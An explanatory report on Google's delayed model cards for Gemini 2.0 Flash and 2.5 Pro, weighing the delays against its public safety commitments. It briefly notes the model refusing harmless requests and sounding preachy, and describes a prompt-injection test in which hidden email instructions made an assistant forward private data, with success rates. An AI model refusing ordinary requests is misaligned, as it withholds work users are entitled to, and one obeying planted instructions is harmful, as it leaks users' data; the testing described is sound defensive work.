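# Google's release of Gemini 2.0 Flash without a model card in early 2025

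## What did Google release, and what documentation was missing?

Gemini 2.0 Flash, the first model in Google's Gemini 2.0 family, was a large language model that generated text in response to text, images, audio or video. Google uses "Flash" for its faster, cheaper Gemini models and "Pro" for its more capable ones. It opened Gemini 2.0 Flash to software developers for production use on 5 February 2025, but did not publish the model card, a short document on the model's uses, limits and safety tests, until 15 April, almost ten weeks later. Much of the press criticism that spring concerned a different model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose missing card Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April.

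### Where model cards come from

Google staff played a large part in inventing the model card. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu et al., 2018) proposed that developers release trained machine learning models with a one- or two-page record. Eight of the paper's nine authors had Google email addresses. It was formally published in January 2019 at a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency.

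Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in response to a series of failures that were discovered too late. Commercial face-detection software, for example, made more errors on darker-skinned women, and outsiders learned this only after companies had started using it. The proposal was modeled on the datasheets that makers of electronic components supply to show how a part performs under different conditions. It suggested nine sections, running from basic details and intended uses through test data and results to ethical considerations and caveats. It put most weight on separate results for different groups of people, such as by sex, age or skin type, because a good average can hide poor results for one group. Mitchell and colleagues also accepted that a company might disclose less than a university would, and wrote that nobody should have to reveal proprietary training techniques.

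Model cards were intended partly for software developers, to help them decide how to design a product. That is hard to do if the card arrives after the product has shipped.

Google's model card for Gemini 2.0 Flash is six pages long and follows the nine sections only loosely. Google also publishes longer technical reports, which the *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025) compares to academic papers. The card is meant to contain the essentials, with the details in the report.

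### From experiment to production

Google first released Gemini 2.0 Flash on 11 December 2024, under the label "experimental". On a help page for developers from that autumn, *Experimental models*, Google had explained that it releases such models to gather feedback, does not offer them for production use and may replace one with another without notice. Demis Hassabis (2024), who runs the company's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, promised in *Introducing Gemini 2.0* that general availability would follow in January. Even so, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote in a note at the top of the same piece that all Gemini users would have access to the experimental model from the day of the announcement.

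On 30 January 2025, Google switched its consumer chatbot, the Gemini app, to 2.0 Flash. Kane (2025), in *Try Gemini 2.0 Flash in the Gemini app*, told users that the older 1.5 models would stay available for "the next few weeks" so they could finish existing conversations. Google removed the "experimental" label at this point, according to Android Authority's *Gemini 2.0 Flash is finally ready for prime time* (2025).

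On 5 February, a few days later than promised, Google announced that developers "can now build production applications with 2.0 Flash". They could use the model through an API, which lets one company's software call another's. This version produced only text, according to Google's release log. *Demand for LLMs* (2025), a study of how much text users ran through competing models, shows use of Gemini 2.0 Flash climbing rapidly after the February release and staying above that of Gemini 2.5 Pro after the newer model arrived in late March.

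| Date | Step | Days until the model card |
|---|---|---|
| 11 December 2024 | Experimental release | 125 |
| 30 January 2025 | Switch of the Gemini app to 2.0 Flash | 75 |
| 5 February 2025 | General availability | 69 |
| 15 April 2025 | Model card | 0 |

The right count depends on how one views an experimental release. The 125-day count is the least fair to Google, which had told developers not to rely on experimental models, although ordinary users could select this one from a menu. The 69-day count is the hardest to dispute because it starts when Google declared the model ready for production. Google shut the model down on 1 June 2026, so it had no card for about a seventh of its time in general availability.

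Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a cheaper model, also seems to have been released without a model card. It became generally available on 25 February 2025, but its card is dated 10 April in *Model cards*, Google DeepMind's index of these documents. Gemini 2.0 Pro never left the experimental stage, and the index has no card for it.

### What Google had already published

Google described safety testing of Gemini 2.0, although it released 2.0 Flash without a model card. In December, Hassabis wrote of "extensive risk assessments", safety evaluations, and work with an internal review group, the Responsibility and Safety Committee. In a short passage on safety in the February announcement, Google wrote that it had trained the 2.0 models with a technique in which Gemini criticises its own answers, and that this had improved their handling of sensitive prompts. It also said it was using automated red-teaming,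 in which software tries to make the model misbehave, to look for risks including indirect prompt injection. In such an attack, someone hides instructions in material that the model is likely to read later, such as an email, in the hope that the model will obey them. The passage contained no test results and did not mention a model card.

Google had documented the model's abilities much better. Its February announcement included a table of scores in ten areas, from general knowledge and coding to video analysis, and the benchmark table in the April card covers the same ten. *Gemini 2.0* (Basu Mallick and Kilpatrick, 2025), a post for developers published on the day of general availability, set out prices and performance. Google Cloud's technical page for the model, *Gemini 2.0 Flash*, even gives the maximum number of images per prompt (3,000). A developer choosing a model in February could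 therefore find out what 2.0 Flash cost and how its abilities compared with those of the 1.5 models. Neither February post gave figures for how often the model produced harmful content or whether that had improved or worsened.

### What the card contained

The first half of Google's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Model Card* (2025) covers the training data in general terms, the hardware and the benchmarks. The safety material begins on the fourth page with a list of the kinds of test Google ran before release. Google ran automated evaluations during and after training. Specialist teams red-teamed the model by hand, and Google also used automated red-teaming. Evaluators from outside the development team ran "assurance evaluations" to inform the release decision, using prompts they kept from the developers. Google also lists evaluations under its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind's rules for assessing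 whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example through weapons or cyberattacks.

The card has no results for most of these. Its numbers come from five automated evaluations, and Google gives each one as a change from an earlier model, Gemini 1.5 Pro 002. On the safety rows, a rise means the new model broke Google's content policies more often. The figure fell by 1.0% for text prompts and rose by 1.5% for image prompts, where the user supplies a picture and the model answers in words. The layout is easy to misread because the figure for the tone of the model's refusals also rose by 1.5%, but there a rise is an improvement.

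The card gives no absolute rates for policy violations, so a reader cannot tell how serious the +1.5% change on image prompts is. Google calls these figures "absolute" changes, which presumably means percentage points. If the older model had broken the policies on 2% of the test's image prompts, the new one would have done so on 3.5%, nearly twice as often. If the older model's rate had been 30%, the new rate would be 31.5%, a difference few developers would care about. Google must have had the rates, because it needed them to calculate the differences. It did publish the actual scores for benchmarks, such as 77.6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 75.8% for Gemini 1.5 Pro on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge across many subjects.

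In the separate assurance evaluations, Google found "a small regression" on image prompts across the whole Gemini 2.0 family. It added that violation rates "remained low", but did not define "low". The regression is in the same direction as the +1.5%, but it comes from different tests and covers several models.

The card still had some use for developers. A developer building a homework helper that accepts photographs, for example, would have had a reason to add an image filter. Google also acknowledges in the card that the model tends to refuse harmless requests (its example is "Do I sound Italian?") and to sound "preachy" when it does. But the card does not break the violations down by type, so the same developer could not tell whether the extra failures on images involved hate speech, sexual content or dangerous instructions. It also lacks findings from human red-teaming, success rates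 for prompt injection, and the results for separate groups of people that were central to Mitchell and colleagues' proposal. A developer who launched on the day of general availability would not have had even the useful information until 69 days later.

The largest gap is the lack of Frontier Safety Framework results. Google names the evaluations in the card but does not even report whether the model stayed below the framework's thresholds. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind research paper, provides some evidence. The researchers gave the experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash 50 hacking challenges that an outside firm had built and kept private. The model solved 11, including 4 of the 28 medium-difficulty challenges and 1 of the 12 hard ones. The researchers concluded that current models mainly help attackers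 work faster and at larger scale, and do not give them breakthrough abilities. These findings are somewhat reassuring, but they cover only one kind of risk and an earlier version than the production model.

### Whether the promised technical report appeared

In the card, Google promised a detailed technical report for each model family and regular reports on dangerous capability evaluations. It never published a separate technical report for Gemini 2.0. In June 2025, more than four months after Gemini 2.0 Flash became generally available, Google's Gemini Team completed *Gemini 2.5* (2025), a joint report that covers the 2.5 models and 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite.

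The joint report fills several of the card's gaps, for example by giving absolute violation rates. When automated attackers tried to draw dangerous content out of the models, they found policy violations 25.2% of the time with Gemini 2.0 Flash, against 43.5% with Gemini 1.5 Pro 002. Because the attackers were hunting for failures, the rates are a poor guide to everyday use, but they show a large improvement that readers could not have learned about from the card.

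The report also has a new version of the card's comparison, this time against Gemini 1.5 Flash 002. Violations fell 12.7% on English text prompts and rose 5.2% on image prompts, with no "egregious" cases among the image failures. The Gemini Team warns that it had since updated the automated text evaluations and that their results are not comparable with those in earlier cards. Because of this and the different baseline, the 5.2% figure does not show that the card understated the image problem. In both comparisons, the model did better than the baseline on text and worse on images.

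The prompt injection results mattered more to anyone who had connected the model to a mailbox. The Gemini Team set up an assistant that could read and send email, then planted a message with hidden instructions to forward the user's private data (invented passport numbers) to an attacker. Three automated methods searched for the most effective wording. Two were less successful against Gemini 2.0 Flash than against Gemini 1.5 Flash, though each still succeeded in about two-thirds of the 500 test scenarios. The third, which uses techniques such as role-play, succeeded in 98.4% of them, up from 82.2%. It was the only method that didn't need access to the model's internal probability scores, which makes it the closest to what a real attacker could do. In February, Google had told developers that it was testing for this kind of attack, but neither that announcement nor the model card included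 the success rates.

The Gemini Team also reports a result broken down by group, as the original model card proposal called for. When shown a photo of a person, the 2.0 and 2.5 models were more likely to make unfounded inferences about people with lighter skin than about those with darker skin, though they made fewer such inferences overall than the 1.5 models.

According to the report, Google's external testers had examined Gemini 2.0 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro but none of the Flash models at the time of writing, because the programme concentrates on the most capable models with the largest jumps in ability. In December 2024, Hassabis had written of working with "trusted testers and external experts". His sentence covered several research prototypes as well as Gemini 2.0 Flash, so both statements can be true, but a reader could easily have taken his to mean that external testers had examined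 Flash.

The report's Frontier Safety Framework results are for Gemini 2.5 Pro and include earlier models only for comparison. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached none of the framework's "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm without further safeguards. On chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the Gemini Team adds that "no current Gemini model" could consistently help a user past the hardest steps. Gemini 2.0 Flash was the weaker model, so it would be surprising if it had reached a level that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not. This is an inference from another model's results, and nobody outside Google could have made it in February.

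## Who raised the alarm, and how did Google answer?

Google's public explanations in spring 2025 mostly concerned Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it had made available to users on 25 March. They are also relevant to Gemini 2.0 Flash because both models lacked a model card at the same time, and because critics began to see the missing cards as a habit.

### The reporting of April 2025

On 3 April, Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch, a technology news site, that Gemini 2.5 Pro had no model card because the company considered the model an "experimental" release. This account of the article comes from *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a timeline by the activist group PauseAI. Google's own dates show that 2.0 Flash also had no card that day. It had been generally available for 57 days, according to Google's release log, and its card came out 12 days later.

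The weekly AI newsletter Transformer raised the alarm before TechCrunch did. Its late March issue, *Google breaks its promises*, called the launch of 2.5 Pro "one of the most irresponsible in recent memory". As the issue pointed out, Google's announcement never used the word "safety". The announcement, which shares the title *Gemini 2.5* with the later technical report, called the model "state-of-the-art on a wide range of benchmarks" and did not mention safety tests. The newsletter argued that when companies regulate themselves, outsiders can check them only through what they publish. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently warned that their own models were close to being useful to someone building a biological weapon. If Google's model was better than theirs, it might also have been more dangerous, but nobody outside the company could tell. Google had not replied to the newsletter before publication.

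Fortune reported the story on 9 April in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025). In a statement to Fortune on 2 April, a Google spokesperson said that the company had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release, and that a report with more safety information and model cards was "forthcoming". The spokesperson did not address whether the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, or its American counterpart had examined the model.

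Google then released three model cards within a week. Google DeepMind's index dates them 10 April for 2.0 Flash-Lite, 15 April for 2.0 Flash and 16 April for 2.5 Pro. The timing suggests that the press may have prompted them, but Google had promised cards before TechCrunch or Fortune published anything, although Fortune was already asking questions.

Criticism continued after publication. On 17 April, Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, quoted an expert who called the new card "meager". A Google spokesperson told them it was "inaccurate" to suggest that the company had reneged on its commitments.

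### How Google documented Gemini 2.5 Pro

Fortune and PauseAI both describe the release stages of 2.5 Pro differently from Google's release log. Kahn and Nolan wrote in Fortune that Google first released the model as a "preview", and PauseAI dates the preview to 16 April, the day Google published the model card. According to the log, the March release was experimental, and the preview began on 4 April, when Google started charging for access. PauseAI's error happens to favour Google, because it leaves out the 12 days in which Google sold access to the model without a card.

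| Date in 2025 | Availability of Gemini 2.5 Pro | Safety documentation |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Experimental release | None |
| 4 April | Paid preview | None |
| 16 April | Unchanged | First model card |
| 28 April | Unchanged | Additions to the card |
| 6 May | New preview version | Unchanged |
| 9 May | Unchanged | Card extended to the new version |
| 17 June | General availability | Joint technical report follows in June |

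A personal blog by ashyadav (2025) gives the date of general availability as 17 June. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, wrote that the longer report seemed to appear in late June, "months after the full version was released". If the blog's date is right, the report came only days after the full version, though the experimental version had been in use for months.

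The first card, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), closely resembled the one for 2.0 Flash. It reported results for the same five automated evaluations, again as changes from Gemini 1.5 Pro 002, and listed Frontier Safety Framework tests without results. But Google said a report on dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help cause severe harm, was "coming soon".

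According to PauseAI, Google updated the card on 28 April to mention unnamed external testers. Google probably added its Frontier Safety Framework results the same day. The 9 May edition of its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) mentions the testers in the section on those results, and by then Google was already correcting some of the figures.

These results mattered because, although the model stayed below the critical capability levels, in cybersecurity it reached an "alert threshold", a lower mark that Google uses as an early warning. A model reaches the next level if it could cut the cost of a major cyberattack to a tenth or less. Google thought a revised model might reach that level within a few months, so it planned to test more often and speed up its work on safeguards. The March version of 2.5 Pro solved 11 of 28 medium and 4 of 12 hard problems in a set of privately held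 hacking challenges. Google DeepMind had earlier given the same challenges to the experimental 2.0 Flash, which solved 4 medium and 1 hard.

The May edition partly answers the newsletter's question about biological weapons. Google found that 2.5 Pro could lower some barriers for attackers with few resources, but could not reliably guide them through the hardest steps. It added that people could already get much of the same material from Gemini 2.0. This is somewhat reassuring about 2.5 Pro, but it is also a reason to have wanted the equivalent results for the 2.0 models in February.

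The few safety figures in the first card changed within a month. On 16 April, Google reported that violations on image prompts had fallen by 4.2 percentage points. By 9 May, the reported drop for the same version of the model was 0.8 points, while the improvement on text prompts had grown from 3.6 points to 7.0. Google had changed its evaluations in between and warned against comparing the new results with those in earlier cards. Both times, as with 2.0 Flash, it gave only the changes in violation rates and not the rates themselves.

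### What the critics thought had happened

Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card "meager." He saw in it "a race to the bottom on AI safety and transparency" as companies hurried their models to market. Kahn and Nolan report his two possible explanations for the missing results. Google might not have finished its safety testing before the release, or even by mid-April. Alternatively, it might have finished but adopted a new policy of withholding the results until it released the model to all its users.

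The idea of a new policy fits poorly with what Google did later. Google published the Frontier Safety Framework results no later than 9 May, more than five weeks before general availability. And if "all users" means the public, they already had the model. Google said in *The latest AI news we announced in March* that it had made the experimental 2.5 Pro available to everyone who used Gemini.

Unfinished testing is harder to rule out. Google's statement of 2 April covered development and assurance evaluations but did not mention tests under the Frontier Safety Framework. In the April card, Google listed those tests among evaluations "held prior to release". In the May edition, it dropped the words "prior to release" and moved the framework to its own section. Google explained there that, after testing the 2.0 models, it had been confident that 2.5 would probably stay below the critical levels.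 The reasoning is that alert thresholds are well below those levels, so if a model stays under a threshold, its near successors should stay under the corresponding critical level.

The rewording may mean that Google released 2.5 Pro partly on the strength of tests on older models and completed the new model's own tests afterwards. It could also be ordinary editing, since the new edition had to cover two versions of the model, and neither edition gives dates for the tests. If Google did rely on the safety margin, the margin was wide enough, because 2.5 Pro crossed the alert threshold but not the level itself. Either way, Google's case for the new model relied on Gemini 2.0 results that it had not published when it released 2.5 Pro, so the gap in the 2.0 documentation affected more than the people using the 2.0 models.

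Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, made a broader complaint to Nolan and Kahn. She said the attitude to generative AI was "let's just bring this to market as quickly as possible" and look at safety later, which nobody would accept for a car or a plane. This goes further than the evidence if it refers to when Google ran its tests, because Google says it did much of its testing before launch. But it is a fair description of what the public could see, since people used 2.5 Pro for three weeks before they could read anything about its safety record, and longer before they learned about the cyber alert.

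### Whether other companies did the same

Wachter and Bankston both thought the problem extended beyond Google. OpenAI had a very similar lapse two months earlier. It launched Deep Research, a tool that carries out long research tasks on the web, with *Introducing deep research* (2025) on 2 February. It published the *Deep Research System Card* (2025), "system card" being its name for a model card, on 25 February. That was 23 days after the launch, compared with 22 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *We're in Deep Research* that there was "not even a public explanation of why there's no public explanation". OpenAI wrote in the card that it had done rigorous safety testing before the launch, a defence similar to Google's. It had also given Transformer some information about that testing on request.

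With GPT-4.1, OpenAI went further and decided not to publish a card at all. It released the model to developers on 14 April, as Willison (2025) noted in *GPT-4.1*, and argued that no safety report was necessary because this was "not a frontier model". Its reasoning models, including o3, beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. Kahn and Nolan objected that OpenAI was also advertising GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, an older model in which its own tests had found certain risks, though not enough to block release. Without new results, outsiders could not know whether GPT-4.1's risks were also low enough for release.

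Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as short as Google's for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and safety researchers criticised both for thin documentation.

Critics could point to more than one company, but the companies' practices were less uniform than "race to the bottom" suggests. OpenAI (2025) published the system card for o3 and o4-mini on 16 April, the day it released them. Google published its 2.5 Pro card the same day, three weeks late. OpenAI was under the same commercial pressure, but could evidently document its most advanced models on time when it chose to. Gemini 2.0 Flash was generally available for 69 days without a card, about three times as long as the gap for Deep Research or 2.5 Pro, yet neither Fortune's April articles nor PauseAI's timeline mentions it.

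### How well Google's answers hold up

Google's claim that it tested before release is believable. For 2.0 Flash, separate evidence supports part of it, since Google DeepMind's researchers had run their hacking challenges on the experimental version. But the claim addresses whether Google was careless with the model, and the complaint was mainly that it had not published its findings. If anything, early testing makes the 2.0 Flash delay harder to understand, because Google would already have had its results and still took ten weeks to put five of them in a six-page document.

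Google was slower to say who had done the testing. Fortune asked the company in April. In August, after a group of UK lawmakers accused Google of breaking its commitments over 2.5 Pro, a spokesperson told Nolan that UK AISI and other outside testers check its models, "and Gemini 2.5 is no exception".

The "experimental" explanation has some merit. Google may replace an experimental model at short notice, so a card could be out of date within weeks. Developers who tried 2.5 Pro in March could also send it only 25 requests a day, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Google makes its reasoning-optimized Gemini 2.5 Pro model available in public preview* (2025).

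Google's explanation was out of date within a day. TechCrunch reported it on 3 April, and on 4 April Google's *Start building with Gemini 2.5 Pro* announced a paid preview that let developers send up to 2,000 requests a minute with no daily cap. The programmer Simon Willison noted that Google used data from the free version to improve its products but did not do so with the paid one, so gathering feedback was no longer the obvious purpose. By then Google's chief executive was calling 2.5 Pro "our most in demand" model, according to The Decoder. Google could still argue that a preview does not need a card because one is due only at general availability. By that standard, the 2.5 Pro card was 62 days early, but the 2.0 Flash card was 69 days late. 2.0 Flash had become generally available on 5 February, so Google could not justify the delay after that date by calling the model "experimental".

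Google did apply the rule consistently to Gemini 2.0 Pro. It released the model as experimental on 5 February and, by Willison's account, was retiring it in favour of 2.5 Pro by 4 April. The public had used it for two months without a model card, and Google never published one. Nothing suggests that Google kept the experimental label to avoid writing a card, but the rule would allow a company to do so.

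Google also said that it publishes a full technical report once per model family. This is a sensible way to avoid repetition, because related models share much of their design and training, but it does not explain a missing model card, since Google writes those for individual models. The timing of a report also depends on how broadly Google defines a family. In the April card, Google described 2.5 Pro as "the next iteration in the Gemini 2.0 series", and the joint technical report, *Gemini 2.5*, treats everything from 2.0 Flash-Lite to 2.5 Pro as one "Gemini 2.X" family. A broad definition delays the report on a family's first models, as happened with 2.0 Flash. Bankston had a different concern, that under this policy Google might stop publishing separate results for versions adapted to tasks such as coding or cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the original model.

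Google appears never to have publicly explained the delay in publishing the 2.0 Flash model card, or called it a mistake. The card, dated 15 April, doesn't explain its timing. Google published several cards that week, so it may have cleared a backlog once people started asking, but this is a guess.

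## Did the delay break Google's commitments?

Google probably did not break the letter of any commitment by publishing the Gemini 2.0 Flash model card late. Two of its three public pledges cover only models at or beyond the frontier, which 2.0 Flash probably was not, and none of the three sets a deadline for reports on individual models. The case that Google broke a commitment is stronger for Gemini 2.5 Pro, because Google itself advertised that model as ahead of its rivals. Even there, the strongest complaint is how little Google disclosed about outside testers, since the pledges set no deadline for that model's card either.

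Google and six other companies made the earliest of these pledges in July 2023, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* followed in October 2023. On 21 May 2024, Google and 15 other organisations agreed to the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024, archived by AGORA). Google also has its own rules, in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025).

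| Text | Models covered | What the company should publish | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House, July 2023 | Those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier" | Safety evaluations, limitations, societal risks, results of adversarial testing | None |
| G7 code, October 2023 | "The most advanced AI systems" | A transparency report for each significant release, including red-teaming results | None |
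| Seoul, May 2024 | Those that "match or exceed" the most advanced models | Capabilities, limitations and suitable uses; how it manages risks; the role of outsiders | None for individual models |
| Frontier Safety Framework, February 2025 | Google's most powerful models | Nothing (it aims to tell governments about some serious risks) | None |

### The White House commitments

Google promised the White House that it would publish a report for every significant public model release "within scope", which meant models more powerful than the "current industry frontier". Whether 2.0 Flash was in scope depends on whether "current" refers to when Google made the promise or when it released the model.

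If "current" refers to the time of each release, the pledge does not cover 2.0 Flash. In its announcement of 5 February 2025, Google (2025) called 2.0 Flash a "workhorse" and released an experimental version of 2.0 Pro, its "best model yet for coding performance and complex prompts". Since 2.0 Flash was not the strongest model in Google's own announcement, it can hardly have been ahead of the whole industry. Nolan and Kahn also understood the pledge to mean the state of the art at the time of release.

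But "current" could also mean current as of July 2023. The scope clause lists models to beat, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Google's own PaLM 2. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) explained the clause as covering models more powerful than any then released. By that standard 2.0 Flash was probably in scope, since by 2025 even a fast, cheap model could beat the GPT-4 of 2023 on most tests. But this reading would add more ordinary models to the "frontier" every year, until it covered nearly everything. A frontier that advances as new models are released seems the more likely meaning, though the wording doesn't settle it.

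The White House changed the clause two months later, when eight more companies signed. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the new version covers models more powerful than the signatory's most advanced model. It is unclear whether this replaced the July wording for Google. If it did, it is harder to say whether the clause covered 2.0 Flash. When the experimental version came out in December 2024, Google's strongest production model was Gemini 1.5 Pro, which 2.0 Flash beat on benchmarks such as MMLU-Pro. But by the day 2.0 Flash became generally available, Google had released 2.0 Pro.

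The case is much clearer for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Nolan and Kahn thought was "almost certainly" within scope. In *Gemini 2.5*, the March announcement, Google wrote that the model had entered LMArena, a leaderboard based on human preferences, in first place "by a significant margin". Calling the release "experimental" does not exempt it, because the pledge concerns public releases and does not mention production use.

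The numbered commitments set no deadline, which helps Google, since it published a card for 2.5 Pro after 22 days. The White House was more specific about what reports should include: evaluations of dangerous capabilities, as far as a company can responsibly disclose them, and effects on fairness and bias. The first 2.5 Pro card had no dangerous capability results. TIME dates the fuller results to 28 April, and the joint technical report added a finding on bias in June. Google therefore took about three months to cover these topics for its best model.

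If the White House pledge did cover 2.0 Flash, the contents of the model card would be a bigger problem than the delay, because Google has published only fragments of the model's dangerous capability results.

Nobody was responsible for deciding whether a company had broken its commitments, and Davis Wright Tremaine noted that the announcement included no enforcement or compliance mechanism. The commitments did outlast the Biden administration, which had obtained them. The government later rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, but Wang and colleagues point out that the companies' commitments "were not undone". Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies against 30 indicators drawn from the text of the commitments, and Google came third with 76.7%, behind OpenAI and Anthropic. Their evidence stops at the end of 2024, so the score doesn't cover either missing card. Two researchers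 scored every company independently and at first disagreed on about a quarter of the scores, partly because the commitments were ambiguous.

### The G7 code of conduct

Under the G7 code, developers should publish transparency reports with "meaningful information for all new significant releases of advanced AI systems". This is broader than the White House pledge because a model doesn't have to beat every rival to count. The code is also vaguer. It applies to "the most advanced AI systems" but includes no criteria for identifying them, and companies should act "in a manner that is commensurate to the risks", which gives them a reason to do less for a weaker model.

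The code clearly covers 2.5 Pro. Whether it covers 2.0 Flash is arguable, but Google's own conduct suggests that it does. On 22 April 2025, a week after publishing the 2.0 Flash card, Google reported on its practices to the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that monitors how companies apply the code. Google (2025) gave Gemini 2.0 as an example of careful deployment, released "in a phased way via trusted testers and subsets of countries". Google could not easily argue that the 2.0 family's main production model falls outside the code after using the family to show that it follows the code.

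The OECD also asked how often companies update their public documentation and how it reflects significant new releases. Google answered that model cards and technical reports "(such as for Gemini 1.5) are published regularly". It pointed to its annual reports on responsible AI for new releases, and added that the results of red-teaming and other tests before release "can be found in technical reports and model cards".

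Gemini 1.5 was a convenient example because, at the time, Google had not published a technical report for any 2.0 or 2.5 model, and the 2.0 Flash card contained no findings from human red-teaming. "Regularly" is too vague to make the answer false, but an official reading it would not have learned that Google had just left a production model without a card for almost ten weeks.

It is also uncertain when Google signed up to the code. Nolan and Kahn give October 2023, while Kevin Bankston, quoted in the same article, places the companies' pledges in 2024. PauseAI (2025), writing about its protest against Google DeepMind, gives 2025. If Google joined after 5 February 2025, it had not yet endorsed the code when 2.0 Flash became generally available. PauseAI alleges only that the 2.5 Pro release broke the White House and G7 pledges "at least in spirit", which seems about right because those pledges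 contain no deadlines.

### The Seoul commitments

The Seoul definition of frontier AI is slightly broader than the White House one because it includes models that only match the most advanced models. 2.0 Flash probably still falls short, for the same reason as before, and the signatories stated that all their promises apply only to frontier AI. 2.5 Pro meets the definition, judging by Google's description of the model.

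The signatories agreed to "publicly report" each model's capabilities, limitations, and appropriate and inappropriate uses. Nolan and TIME both wrote that this promise extended to risk assessments, but a separate paragraph with more exceptions covers those. Google reported the capabilities of 2.5 Pro at length on the day of release, but did not report its limitations until it published the model card.

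Three of the numbered paragraphs matter for 2.5 Pro. Under paragraph I, companies assess a model's risks before deploying it and "should also consider" outside evaluations "as appropriate". Google says it tested the model before release. The timing of its Frontier Safety Framework tests is unclear, but no public evidence shows that it skipped the assessment. Under paragraph VII, companies commit to telling the public how they carry out their risk management, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit. Google could have cited that exception for some details, but it is a poor excuse for publishing nothing, since Google later published the results.

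Paragraph VIII, the most awkward for Google, commits companies to explain "how, if at all, external actors, such as governments" take part in assessing their models' risks. PauseAI argues that Google "explicitly violated" this by not stating whether governments had tested 2.5 Pro, even when reporters asked. The charge has merit because Google confirmed UK AISI's involvement only in late August, five months after release.

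"Explicitly" goes too far, though, because Paragraph VIII does not require an explanation for each model and can be read as a promise to describe the general process. Google described that process to the OECD in April. It wrote that outside groups design their own tests, with some working full time and others one or two days a week, and that the groups for Gemini 1.5 had included "a government body", which it did not name. On this reading, Google had partly kept the promise within a month of releasing 2.5 Pro, though on the stricter reading it was months late. The paragraph also includes the words "if at all", so if no outsider had tested the model, Google could have met the requirement by saying so. Google did something close to this for 2.0 Flash in June, when it disclosed in the joint technical report that external testers had not examined any of the Flash models.

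### What Google's own framework promised

The only firm deadline agreed in Seoul was for each company to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France. Google had published the first version of its framework four days before the Seoul meeting, and published version 2.0 of the framework on 4 February 2025, the day before Gemini 2.0 Flash became generally available.

Version 2.0 of Google's framework contains no promise to publish test results. Its section on disclosure applies only when Google judges that a model has reached a critical capability level and poses "an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". Google then "aims" to inform the appropriate government authorities where doing so would help the development of safe AI, and may also consider telling other organisations. 2.5 Pro reached no critical level, so the section applied neither to it nor to the weaker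 2.0 Flash. Google could follow the framework fully without telling the public anything about a model, which makes the framework a weak way to deliver the transparency Google had promised in Seoul.

Under the framework, if a model reaches a critical level, Google must approve a safety case, a structured argument that it has reduced the risks enough, before "general availability deployment". A footnote defines this as public deployment "intended for production use" and without significant restrictions on users or uses. An experimental release does not meet that definition, however many people have access. Google's label therefore affects when a safety case is required as well as when a model card is due. The definition would allow Google to open an experimental version of a future, more dangerous model to the public before approving the safety case, although other parts of the framework might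 lead it to hold the model back.

### Whether a late report keeps the promise

Even without a deadline, a report can come too late to meet the commitments. If Google had published the 2.0 Flash card after shutting the model down, it would have kept the literal promise to report, but the card would have been useless to anyone choosing a model. The White House asked for reports so that people would know what the AI they were using could and could not do. The G7 wanted reports clear enough for users and the companies deploying a model to interpret its output. Both aims require people to have the information while they are deciding whether and how to use the model, so the natural time to publish it is at release.

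The introduction to the White House text supports the same reading. It describes a duty to make sure products are safe "before introducing them to the public", which includes "making the results of those assessments public". Because this is a statement of principle outside the numbered commitments, it is weak evidence of what companies were required to do, but better evidence of what the White House thought they had agreed to.

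Some delay may be reasonable, because a same-day deadline could push a company to rush its tests or take safety staff away from fixing problems to write them up. That might excuse the 22 days for 2.5 Pro, particularly if the testing was complete. The 69 days for 2.0 Flash are harder to excuse, because the public had already been using the experimental version for eight weeks before general availability. Google could also have announced a grace period when it made its promises, if it thought it needed one.

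The 2.0 Flash delay did more to undermine the commitments' purpose of informing developers about a model's limits, since developers were building products on 2.0 Flash throughout the ten weeks. The 2.5 Pro delay was worse for anyone worried about weapons or cyberattacks, because that model had the cyber alert.

### The lawmakers' letter and UK AISI's access

The most prominent accusation of a broken promise came on 29 August 2025, in PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis*. Sixty UK parliamentarians had signed it when it was published, and 63 have now signed. They include MPs, peers (among them the former defence secretary Des Browne) and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. PauseAI's volunteers had emailed their MPs to ask them to sign.

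The signatories accused Google DeepMind of a "failure to honour" the Seoul commitments with 2.5 Pro, citing paragraph VIII in particular. They objected that no safety report had accompanied the release, that the eventual card lacked substantive detail on external evaluations, and that Google had refused to tell journalists whether government bodies had taken part. They made three requests:

1. Google should define deployment in line with common understanding: "when a model is publicly accessible, it is deployed".
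2. It should publish a specific timeline for releasing safety evaluation reports on all future models.
3. For each release, it should name the government agencies and independent testers involved, and give the exact timing of their tests.

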